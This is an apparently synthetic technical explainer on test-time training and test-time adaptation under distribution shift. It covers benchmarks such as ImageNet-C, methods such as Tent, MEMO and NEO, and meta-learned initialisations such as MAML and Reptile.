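# Test-time training and test-time adaptation under distribution shift: when updating a model on each input helps, and how it compares with meta-learned initialisations

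## What distribution shift does to a trained model

Test-time training and test-time adaptation update a machine-learning model while it is in use. Developers ordinarily train a model once, freeze it, and run it on whatever inputs arrive. That works well enough while the new inputs resemble the training data, but accuracy can fall a long way when, for example, a camera lens frosts over or a hospital replaces its scanner. Test-time methods try to recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the model on the inputs it has to handle, usually without the correct answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave test-time training its current name in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* and tried it on image classifiers.

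Meta-learning is an older approach to the same problem. During training, methods such as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learn starting parameters that a few later updates can improve substantially. Developers can combine meta-learning with test-time updates, but this takes more computation, and it is hard to predict how much the meta-learning will help.

### Training in brief

A model of this kind is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, usually written θ. A loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and a gradient step moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers it:

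θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each parameter update. If η is too large the parameters overshoot, and if it is too small they barely change. Training repeats the update over many small batches of examples, which leaves plenty of time to correct for a poor choice of η, but a model that updates itself in use may get only one step before making a prediction.

Self-supervised learning makes each training label from the input itself, whereas supervised learning relies on labels that people provide. Sun and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the model to predict the angle. Other common tasks are filling in a hidden part of an image and predicting the next word of a text. Because these tasks need no annotation, they are still available after release, when inputs come without labels.

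### Kinds of shift

Training lowers a model's average loss on examples from one distribution, p(x, y), the joint probability of inputs x and labels y. Distribution shift is any difference between this source distribution and the target distribution the model faces in use. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, classify shifts by which factor changes when the joint probability is split in either of two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y).

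In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct label stays the same. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) gives the example of wildfire smoke, which casts an orange haze over familiar objects. The correct label for a car in the haze is still "car". The shift can still hurt a classifier because a trained model only approximates the correct rule, and does so best where it had training data. Orange photographs lie outside that region.

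Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that reliably predicts pneumonia from symptoms outside the flu season. When the season starts, cases surge, and although pneumonia still causes the same symptoms, a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have it. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.31. If 30% have it, the probability is 0.63. A model that still predicts 0.31 will miss cases.

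Xiao and Snoek list two more types of shift. Conditional shift changes what members of a class look like but not how frequent each class is. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, for instance because annotators have adopted a different convention.

The type of shift matters for any method that learns from unlabelled inputs. Smoke is visible in the photographs, so an update can in principle respond to it. Under pure concept shift, the unlabelled inputs look the same as in training, so they give a method nothing to learn about the shift. Under label shift, the mix of inputs changes only because the classes arrive in new proportions, and a method that treats this as a change in appearance may adjust the wrong thing. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) makes the general point that correction is impossible without some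 assumption about how the joint distribution has changed. According to Xiao and Snoek, most test-time adaptation work assumes covariate shift, though some newer methods address label shift or both at once.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

The standard tests in this field come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

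| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, so ImageNet-C consists of 75 damaged copies of the test set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the corruptions, since the benchmarks are meant to measure how a model copes with damage that its developers did not anticipate.

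ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier that has long been the usual baseline, classifies 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly but only about 18% of corrupted ones, in figures that Sreeram and colleagues cite. The 18% is an average over 15 corruptions at the highest severity. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) lists the unadapted network's error for each corruption, including 97.8% under Gaussian noise, 94.6% under changed contrast, 68.4% under JPEG compression and 41.1% under changed brightness. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports 39.2% accuracy for the same architecture when averaged over all five severities. Papers on test-time adaptation mostly report only the highest severity, so their baselines are low and leave a lot of room for improvement.

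Some papers instead report mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, a much older network, then average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which is close to its 76.1% accuracy on clean images only by coincidence. Much of its improvement over AlexNet comes from being a better classifier in general, with a clean error of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement between the two networks in how much corruption increased the error.

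At severity 5, the benchmark's corruptions often hide the object altogether, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out. If nobody could tell what a picture shows, the relation between input and label has changed too, and the example is no longer a clean case of covariate shift. The usual protocol also favours adaptive methods. It runs each corruption separately, so a method that keeps its updates sees tens of thousands of images in a row with the same kind and strength of damage. Few deployed cameras work under such steady conditions.

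Researchers still use ImageNet-C. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports results on it at severity 5, with ResNet-50 as one of its two networks. The paper also includes datasets whose shifts were not generated by an algorithm: artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. These datasets differ from the training data in style and content, so a method that handles noise well may help little on them.

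### Other remedies, and the data they need

Updating a model at test time is one of several responses to shift. They differ mainly in what data they require and when.

| Approach | Data it needs | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wider training data | More varied source examples, nothing from the target | Before release |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, together | During training |
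| Source-free domain adaptation | The source model and the whole unlabelled target set | After training, before any prediction |
| Fine-tuning | The source model and labelled target examples | After training, before use on the target |
| In-context learning | Instructions or worked examples in the prompt | During use, with no change to the parameters |
| Test-time training | A source model trained with an auxiliary task, and the current unlabelled inputs | During use, usually before each prediction |
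| Fully test-time adaptation | Any suitable source model and the current unlabelled inputs | During use |

Wider training is the most convenient option for whoever runs the model, because it requires no work after release. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter image model trained without human labels. With its parameters frozen and a simple classifier trained on top, it reaches 88.4% on ImageNet and an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better; its predecessor DINOv2 scores 24.1. The 18% accuracy of ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model behaves under corruption, and a gain from adapting ResNet-50 may not carry over to a stronger network with less accuracy to recover. However, Sreeram and colleagues argue that no training set can include every combination of conditions that occurs in practice. In earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich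 review, training on one type of blur did not protect a network against others.

Domain adaptation requires developers to know where the model will be deployed. They gather unlabelled inputs from the target and train on them alongside the labelled source data. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, point out that needing to keep the source data can rule out this method for medical records and other private data. The source-free variant doesn't need the source data, but it still needs the whole target set before it makes its final predictions. Fine-tuning needs labels from the target. Where they exist, these labels are the most direct evidence available, and they are the only information in the table, apart from examples in a prompt, that could reveal a concept shift.

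In in-context learning, a user puts a few solved examples in a language model's prompt, and the model handles a new case in the same way without any change to its parameters. The network's internal state does change as it reads the prompt, which blurs the distinction from test-time updating. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, use feedback to separate the two. A language model ordinarily stores intermediate results, known as its key-value cache, as it reads a prompt. They count changes to this cache as learning only if a signal from the test data drives a deliberate update to it.

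Test-time methods suit cases where the shift is unexpected, labels are missing and predictions cannot wait for new data to be collected. Test-time training in its 2020 form requires the developer to include a self-supervised auxiliary task in the original training, whereas fully test-time adaptation works on a model that has already been trained without one. A developer could also combine these approaches by training on varied data and still updating the model during use.

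### Keeping or discarding the update

Two test-time methods with the same update rule can behave very differently depending on what happens after the prediction. Write θ₀ for the parameters of the source model, x_t for the t-th input and U for the update. Episodic adaptation computes

θ_t = U(θ₀, x_t),

predicts with θ_t, and restores θ₀ before the next input. Online adaptation carries the result forward:

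θ_t = U(θ_{t−1}, x_t).

An episodic method gives the same predictions regardless of input order, and a bad update affects only one prediction, but each update uses only a single input or batch. An online method accumulates information about the new conditions, but its errors also carry over to later inputs. Sun and colleagues recommend the online version, assuming that the test inputs come from the same shifted distribution or from one that changes smoothly. A stream that jumps from fog to darkness and back violates this assumption.

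Terminology varies between papers. Sun and colleagues call their episodic version the standard one. Liang and colleagues use the term "test-time batch adaptation" when each batch is handled independently. *Back to the Source* (2022) uses "episodic" for inference that treats every input independently, as defined above. Alfarra and colleagues use the same word for a procedure that resets the model only when the stream changes to a new corruption type, so updates accumulate within each type. A table of "episodic" errors in their paper therefore contains results for online methods and is not comparable with per-input results in another paper.

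### The second meaning of "test-time training"

Since 2024 the name has also covered something else. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed a new kind of layer for models that process sequences such as text. Ordinary recurrent layers summarise what they have read in a list of numbers of fixed size. In a "TTT layer" the summary is itself a small model with weights W, and each new token x_t (a word or a piece of one) triggers a gradient step on a self-supervised loss ℓ:

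W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

The layer then computes its output from x_t with the updated weights. The aim is to give the model a memory for long texts that uses the same amount of compute per token however much the model has read. These layers can be used without any shift between training and test data, and the updates run during training as well as in use. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) traces the development from the 2020 method to these layers, through work in which the outer training process determines the self-supervised task.

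TTT layers may not learn in the ordinary sense. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained several networks from scratch with the sign of the inner update reversed, so that every step increased the inner loss. Performance barely changed, and one image classifier's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.61%. They also proved that a broad class of these layers is mathematically a form of linear attention, a known mechanism that needs less computation than the attention in standard language models. Results for TTT layers are therefore weak evidence about whether a classifier should update itself on a foggy photograph.

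The proof by Liu and colleagues concerns layers with their own internal loss. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead let a language model keep training on next-word prediction over the text it is reading. In a small test, a conventionally trained starting point gained little from this, so they meta-learned the starting point.

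## How a model is updated on test inputs

Training on test inputs predates the terms "test-time training" and "test-time adaptation". In transductive learning, a line of work from the 1990s, an algorithm receives the unlabelled test points together with the labelled training set and labels only those points, which can be easier than finding a rule for every possible input. Xiao and Snoek trace the idea to Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one. Related "local learning" methods fit a small model to the training examples nearest each test input. Sun and colleagues cite a more recent inspiration, a 2018 method by Shocher and colleagues for super-resolution, the task of enlarging an image while keeping it sharp. The method shrinks the test image, trains a network to undo the shrinking, and then applies the network to the full-size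 image.

### Rotation prediction

A super-resolution model can learn from the test image because shrinking the image produces an input whose correct output is the original. No similar step produces the label "dog" from a photograph of a dog, so Sun and colleagues also train the classifier on the rotation task, with most of the network shared between the two tasks.

The network is Y-shaped. Its lower layers, with parameters θ_e, form a feature extractor that turns an image into a set of numbers called features, which two branches take as input. The main branch (θ_m) outputs the object's class, and the rotation branch (θ_s) outputs one of four angles. The branches split after the second of three groups of layers in the 26-layer network for CIFAR-10, and after the third of four in the 18-layer network for ImageNet.

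Before release, joint training minimises the sum of both losses over the n labelled training images:

(1/n) Σ_i [ℓ_m(x_i, y_i; θ_e, θ_m) + ℓ_s(x_i; θ_e, θ_s)]

The rotation loss ℓ_s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true angle. Blind guessing among four angles costs 1.39, and a probability of 0.95 on the right angle costs 0.05. When a test image x arrives, the method uses ℓ_s alone:

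1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of x, rotate them, and compute the rotation loss.
2. Take a gradient step on θ_e. In the episodic version, repeat for ten steps, with a new batch each time and the learning rate from the end of training (0.001).
3. Classify x with the updated θ_e and the original θ_m.
4. Restore θ_e before the next image. The online version keeps it and takes only one step per image.

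Updating the rotation branch as well makes almost no difference. The classification branch never changes, so its accuracy improves only if the features that help predict how a foggy photograph was rotated are also features it uses to recognise the object. Joint training is meant to make both branches depend on the same features.

The choice of normalisation layer matters for later methods. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages over a batch of inputs. A batch made of copies of one picture gives poor averages, so Sun and colleagues used group normalisation, which normalises each input separately.

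### Masked reconstruction

Predicting an image's rotation is not always a useful task. Sun and colleagues found no gain on video frames of airplanes. Black margins on two sides of the frames gave the angle away, and when a plane appeared against plain sky, even a person often could not tell which way was up. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem more generally. In an outdoor scene, the horizon alone reveals the angle, so the network can solve the task without examining the object. In a picture of a frog taken from above, every angle looks equally plausible, so the network has nothing to learn.

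Their replacement, TTT-MAE, hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. It uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. From about 196 patches the method hides 75%, chosen at random. An encoder f receives the visible quarter, and a small decoder g predicts the pixels of the rest. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels over the hidden patches:

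(f_x, g_x) = argmin over f, g of ℓ_s(g(f(mask(x))), x)

The method takes 20 gradient steps on the encoder and decoder together. Each step uses 128 copies of the image, each with a different random mask. The classifier then receives the encoder's output for the unmasked image, and the encoder and decoder return to their original parameters.

Gandelsman and colleagues also changed the training. They started with an encoder and decoder already trained to reconstruct ImageNet images, froze the encoder, and trained only a new classification head on top. Fine-tuning the encoder and head together on labelled images is more common, and it produced a better fixed model on most corruptions. But fine-tuning specialises the encoder for recognition. Test-time steps then adapt it to reconstruction again, and it loses the features that the head relies on. Joint training, the method used in 2020, was less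 accurate than the frozen encoder on ordinary ImageNet images.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also mattered. With AdamW, which had trained the original encoder, accuracy fell if the updates went on too long, whereas stochastic gradient descent with momentum kept improving it past 20 steps. During training, a developer can stop when accuracy on a held-out set peaks, but accuracy can't be measured on a single unlabelled test image, so a method that gets worse with extra steps is hard to use.

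### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation offers a much cheaper kind of update. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 represents an image as many grids of numbers, called channels. A batch-normalisation layer centres and rescales each channel, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ,  x′ = γx̂ + β

During training, batch normalization computes each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch. At test time, it normally uses fixed averages from the training data instead. Fog or noise shifts a channel's mean and standard deviation away from these stored values, so later layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) showed this drift in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10-C in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. They recompute μ and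 σ from each test batch in one forward pass, with no loss or gradient.

A small batch gives noisy estimates. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* therefore mixes the stored training statistics (μ_s, σ_s²) with those of the n test images (μ_t, σ_t²):

μ̄ = [N/(N+n)] μ_s + [n/(N+n)] μ_t,

and likewise for the variance. N acts as a number of imaginary training images. Suppose a channel had mean 0 in training and has mean 2 on the test images. With N = 16 and eight test images, the layer uses a mean of 0.67; with a single test image it uses 0.12, a small and cautious correction. With N = 0, which ignores the training statistics, the authors needed about eight images to beat the unadapted ResNet-50. With N = 16, one image was enough to lower its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. Larger batches brought it to 62.2, most of the way by 16 to 32 images.

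The correction is complete only if the shift changes nothing but each channel's mean and variance. This seems to be a fair approximation for the synthetic corruptions, since all 25 standard classifiers tested improved. But of two classifiers first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the smaller barely changed (51.7 to 51.6) and the larger got worse (45.7 to 47.3). Nado and colleagues also report mixed results after large-scale pre-training and weaker results under natural shifts. The method also requires batch-normalisation layers. Most transformers use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input separately and so has no stored averages to replace.

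### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, start from re-estimated statistics and add a gradient step. Their loss is the entropy of the model's own predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when the classes are level. On CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted set with 100 classes, low-entropy predictions were more often correct, and entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. These two regularities are the case for using entropy as a stand-in for the missing label.

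Tent trains only the scales γ and shifts β in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. For each batch of 64 images (128 on the smaller datasets), it re-estimates μ and σ during the forward pass, makes its predictions, computes the gradient of their average entropy, and updates γ and β. Because the predictions come before the update, each gradient step by default affects only later batches, and the first batch gets the same predictions as it would from re-estimating μ and σ alone. A second forward pass would apply the update to the same batch, but it takes more computation.

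Wang and colleagues restrict the update to γ and β for stability. When they let the entropy gradient change all the parameters, the model never did better than it had without adaptation. Updating only the last layer improved results at first and then made them worse. Updating only γ and β gave ResNet-50 an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, compared with 49.9% for re-estimation alone.

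Published results for Tent on transformers are not always comparable, because implementations differ in which parameters they update. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, point out that the standard code selects only batch-normalisation parameters. It found none in their four networks with layer normalisation, so it returned the source model's predictions unchanged. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, report that Tent raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 59.6% on ImageNet-C, so their version must have updated the layer-normalisation parameters.

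### What an entropy step can change

Entropy makes no reference to the correct answer, and a small calculation shows how much that limits it. Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, that gives A a probability of 0.60. Classifiers compute such probabilities from an unbounded score, the logit z, by p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here z = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, and the entropy is 0.673, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. The gradient of entropy with respect to the logit is

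dH/dz = −z p(1 − p) = −0.405 × 0.24 = −0.097.

A gradient step of size 5, taken directly on the logit, gives

z_new = 0.405 + 5 × 0.097 ≈ 0.89,

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 and an entropy of 0.60. The step is the same whichever class is correct. If the image does belong to A, the model is now rightly more confident. If it belongs to B, the prediction was wrong before and is now wrong with more confidence.

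In general, a step of size η gives z_new = z[1 + ηp(1 − p)]. The factor in brackets is always greater than one, so z moves away from zero, and the predicted class stays the same whatever the step size or number of steps. With more than two classes, the step adds ηp_k(ln p_k + H) to each logit. This amount is largest for the most likely class, so that class stays the prediction. Wang and colleagues note that a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most likely class. They avoid it by optimising parameters shared across a whole batch.

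Sharing makes a real difference. Suppose three images pass through a model with one adjustable number, a shift b that it adds to every logit, much as β shifts a whole channel. One step of size 5 on the average entropy sets b to 0.62:

| Image | Logit before | Probability of A before | Logit after | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 2.12 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
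| 3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The third image's predicted class has changed. Its own entropy gradient favoured the original class, but the gradients from the two more confident images outweighed it. If fog had lowered all three logits by a similar amount, the shared shift reverses part of that effect and the new prediction is probably correct. But if the third image belongs to B, the update has introduced an error. Minimising entropy can improve accuracy only when confident predictions correct uncertain ones in this way, through shared parameters.

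The confident predictions therefore have to be mostly right for the update to help. When Wang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. By the same mechanism, repeated updates can push every input towards a few classes, which is the collapse seen in experiments on long streams.

### Agreement across copies of one input

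An online service may receive one image at a time, in which case there are no other images to share parameters with. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, make a batch out of the single image. They create B altered copies with AugMix, a procedure that blends simple image operations and deliberately leaves out any that resemble the benchmark corruptions. The model predicts a class distribution for each copy, and the method averages these distributions:

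p̄ = (1/B) Σ_i p(y | copy i)

The loss is the entropy of this average, H(p̄). MEMO takes one gradient step on all the parameters, classifies the original image with the updated model, and discards the update. If the network has batch-normalisation layers, MEMO also mixes the image's statistics with the training statistics, using N = 16.

MEMO's loss is the entropy of the model's average prediction across copies of an image, so it is low only when the predictions are confident and agree. Suppose one copy gives class A a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.20, so a loss that averaged the two entropies would already be low. The averaged prediction is 50:50, which has the maximum entropy of 0.693. Minimising MEMO's loss can therefore change the predicted class of a single image. If the model leans slightly towards B on the original but firmly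 towards A on most of the copies, the update moves its prediction towards A.

The distinction has made little difference in practice. Using the average of the entropies instead raised the error on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.6% to 20.0%, compared with 22.5% for the unadapted model. A plausible reason is that the network processes every copy with the same parameters, so even the simpler loss lets confident predictions on some copies influence uncertain predictions on others.

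MEMO can be applied to any model that outputs probabilities and allows gradients, with no change to training. It depends on choosing alterations that don't change the correct label, and on resetting the model after each input. When Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate in preliminary trials, the model tended to predict the same label for every input with full confidence.

A more recent method for single inputs, OriTTA, gets its information from the classifier instead of from copies. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, observe that the last layer stays frozen during adaptation, so each class keeps the same region of feature space while a corruption displaces the features. Before any test data arrive, OriTTA uses the last layer and one synthetic image per class to calculate an ideal point for each class. At test time it adjusts the normalisation parameters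 only when an image's features already lie near the ideal point of their predicted class, and the adjustment moves them closer. This does little for the selected image, whose class was already fairly clear, but the parameters are shared, so the features of less certain images move too. OriTTA also keeps one past image per predicted class, realigns these at intervals, and restores the source model if the stored images begin to concentrate in a few classes.

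### Methods without gradients

Tent, MEMO and both forms of test-time training need backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. It keeps the intermediate results of many layers in memory, and it fails on some models compressed to low-precision numbers. Some chips built only for prediction do not support it. Niu and colleagues sort the alternatives into methods that still search for better parameters, using only forward passes through the network, and methods that calculate a correction directly.

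Zhang and colleagues take the search route. ZOTTA, their 2026 method, estimates the gradient by trial. It nudges the parameters by a small amount c in a random direction u, measures the loss, nudges them the opposite way, and measures again. Averaging over k random directions gives

ĝ = (1/k) Σ_i {[L(θ + cu_i) − L(θ − cu_i)]/(2c)} u_i.

The normalisation layers of a base-size vision transformer have around 38,000 adjustable parameters, so trying a few random directions reveals very little about the best one. In ZOTTA's experiments, the naive estimate was almost unrelated to the true gradient. Before adapting, ZOTTA therefore compares 64 familiar and 64 shifted images at every layer and freezes the layers that respond similarly to both. It also replaces entropy, which fluctuates too much when the parameters change slightly, with a loss that brings the average features of the test images closer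 to those of the training data.

With batches of 64 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, ZOTTA raised the transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 66.6%. FOA, an older search method, reached 62.4% with the same number of forward passes. FOA adds a few extra vectors to the transformer's input and improves them with an evolution strategy, which samples candidates and keeps shifting the search towards the better ones (*Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2026). DeYO, the best method with true gradients in the same comparison, reached 68.2%, so ZOTTA's estimated gradients were somewhat less accurate but needed much less memory.

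Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, calculate a correction directly, and theirs is about as simple as one could be. They found that a corruption moves the embeddings, the features just before the last layer, by a vector that is largely the same for every image. They estimate it with a running mean of the test embeddings and subtract it before classifying. For the i-th batch B_i, with h the network up to its last layer,

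μ_i = [(i − 1)/i] μ_{i−1} + (1/i) · mean of h(B_i), and the last layer receives h(x) − μ_i.

This works without any source data because, in theory, the clean embeddings of a thoroughly trained classifier with balanced classes average to zero, so any nonzero mean in the test embeddings is due to the shift. The measurements fit the theory fairly well. Under heavy Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings of the same image (1 if they point the same way, −1 if opposite) was −0.44. Subtracting the test mean raised it to 0.49, close to the 0.51 achieved by subtracting the true average displacement. After one batch of 64 images, a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C had risen from 55.6% to 59.2%. If the first batch is a single image, the first prediction is uninformative, because the mean equals that image's embedding and subtracting it leaves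 zero.

CASTER, a method by Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, corrects the classifier instead of the features. From labelled source data it stores each class's mean and covariance, which describe where the class lies in feature space and how it spreads. For each test batch it calculates the linear map and shift that turn the overall source statistics into those of the batch, and applies them to every class. In one dimension, if the source features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the batch has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, a class centred at 1 moves to 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. CASTER then assigns each image to the class whose transformed mean and covariance fit it best. On CIFAR-100-C this raised the average accuracy of the networks with layer normalisation from 65.1% to 68.1%, while standard Tent had no effect on them. On the two networks with batch normalisation it reached 63.4%, against 62.9%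 for Tent.

On ImageNet-C, always applying CASTER's correction lowered accuracy by 21.2 percentage points, because a batch of 64 images can contain at most 64 of the 1,000 classes. CASTER therefore checks whether the confident images land close to their classes once the map is undone, and uses the unadapted model if they do not. On ImageNet-C, this check rejected every batch. T3A, an older method, has a similar weakness because it rebuilds one prototype per class by averaging the features of the most confident test images. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.4 points from T3A on the transformer. NEO estimates a single vector from the whole batch, so it makes much better use of 64 images.

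| Method | Loss | What changes | Must training change? | Smallest usable batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Error in predicting the image's rotation | Shared feature extractor | Yes: joint training with a rotation branch | 1 |
| TTT-MAE | Pixel error on hidden patches | Encoder and decoder | Yes: an encoder pre-trained on reconstruction, then a head trained with the encoder frozen | 1 |
| Normalisation re-estimation | None | Stored means and variances | No, but the network needs batch normalisation | About 8, or 1 when mixed with training statistics |
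| Tent | Average entropy of the predictions | Normalisation statistics, scales and shifts | No, but the standard code needs batch normalisation | More than 1; originally 64 or 128 |
| MEMO | Entropy of the average prediction over altered copies | All parameters | No | 1 |
| OriTTA | Distance from fixed class positions | Normalisation parameters | No | 1 |
| ZOTTA | Mismatch with source feature statistics | Selected normalisation layers | No, but it needs source feature statistics | 64 in the main tests |
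| NEO | None | A running mean, subtracted from the features | No | 1, after the first image |
| CASTER | None | Stored class means and covariances | No, but it needs labelled source data once | Depends on the number of classes; 64 is too few for 1,000 |

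## How a meta-learned initialisation is trained, and how it differs

The methods in the table above all start from a model that was trained without regard to the later update. Even the joint training in the 2020 form of test-time training does not measure whether a later rotation step will improve classification. Tandon and colleagues describe the same mismatch in language models that keep learning from the text they read. Meta-learning removes this mismatch by including the update in training. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known method of this kind.

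### Tasks, inner loop and outer loop

MAML trains on a collection of tasks, each with its own small dataset. Researchers have mostly tested it on few-shot classification, where a task is to tell N classes apart given K labelled examples of each. MiniImageNet, a common benchmark, has 64 classes for training, 12 for validation and 24 for testing. A five-way, one-shot task has a support set, which contains one labelled picture from each of five randomly chosen classes, and a query set, which contains other pictures of the same classes. The test tasks use classes that never appear in training, so a model can't succeed by memorising the training classes.

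Write θ for the starting parameters and S_i and Q_i for the support and query sets of task i. Each round of training has two parts:

1. Inner loop. For every task in a small batch of tasks, start from θ and take a gradient step on the support set: θ_i′ = θ − α∇L(θ; S_i).
2. Outer loop. Measure the loss of each θ_i′ on its query set, add up the losses, and change θ to reduce the total: θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ_i L(θ_i′; Q_i).

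The rates α and β set the sizes of the inner and outer steps. MAML discards the adapted parameters θ_i′ after each round and keeps only θ. Written as one objective, the training problem is

min over θ of Σ_i L(θ − α∇L(θ; S_i); Q_i).

Faced with a new task after training, a user runs only the inner loop, on the new task's labelled examples.

A regression problem shows why this can work where ordinary training fails. Finn and colleagues made each task a sine wave with its own height and phase, and gave the model a few points from the curve. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses a version where the phase is completely random, so the average of all the curves is zero everywhere. A network trained on all the tasks together learns to output zero, and nothing in its training makes it easy to adapt to a particular sine wave. MAML's starting network also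 outputs roughly zero, but its internal features let it fit a new wave quickly. In Finn and colleagues' experiment, it could infer the shape of the wave over the whole range even when all the points came from one half. It also kept improving with more inner steps, although they had trained it for only one.

### The gradient through a gradient

The outer loop needs the gradient of the query loss with respect to θ, but the query loss depends on θ only through θ_i′. With one inner step, the chain rule gives

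∇_θ L(θ_i′; Q_i) = [I − α∇²L(θ; S_i)] ∇L(θ_i′; Q_i).

A small change in θ directly shifts the end point θ_i′ by the same amount, which accounts for the identity matrix I. It also changes the support gradient used in the inner step, and hence the step itself. The Hessian ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how the gradient changes.

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the calculation uses only its product with one vector. Computing that product takes an additional backward pass through the network, without writing out the Hessian. Each inner step adds a bracketed factor, so with k steps the software has to backpropagate through all k. Nichol and colleagues therefore consider MAML a poor match for problems that need many steps at test time.

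### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML replaces the bracket with the identity matrix, so the outer loop updates θ with the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters θ_i′. Finn and colleagues found this about 33% faster. On MiniImageNet it reached 48.1% accuracy with one example per class, compared with 48.7% for full MAML, and both reached 63.1% with five. They suggest accuracy was similar because the network's piecewise-linear units make most second derivatives close to zero. But on 20-way, one-shot Omniglot, a benchmark of handwritten characters, Nichol and colleagues obtained 89.4% with first-order MAML, compared with 95.8% for full MAML. The accuracy of first-order MAML also fell when the final batch, which supplies the outer gradient, reused examples from earlier inner steps.

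Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, needs no query set at all. It takes k ordinary gradient steps on a task, arrives at parameters θ_k, and moves the start part of the way towards them:

θ ← θ + ε(θ_k − θ).

With one inner step (k = 1), the average movement is an ordinary gradient step on the tasks' average loss, so Reptile is the same as joint training, which minimises that loss with no inner step. The two differ only when k is 2 or more, because the second gradient is computed at the weights the first step produced.

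Nichol and colleagues expanded the MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile updates as series in the inner step size α. Each update contains a term that lowers the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. Each also contains a term that makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on another. For two inner batches, the weight of the second term relative to the first is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile. The approximation holds only when α times the number of steps is small.

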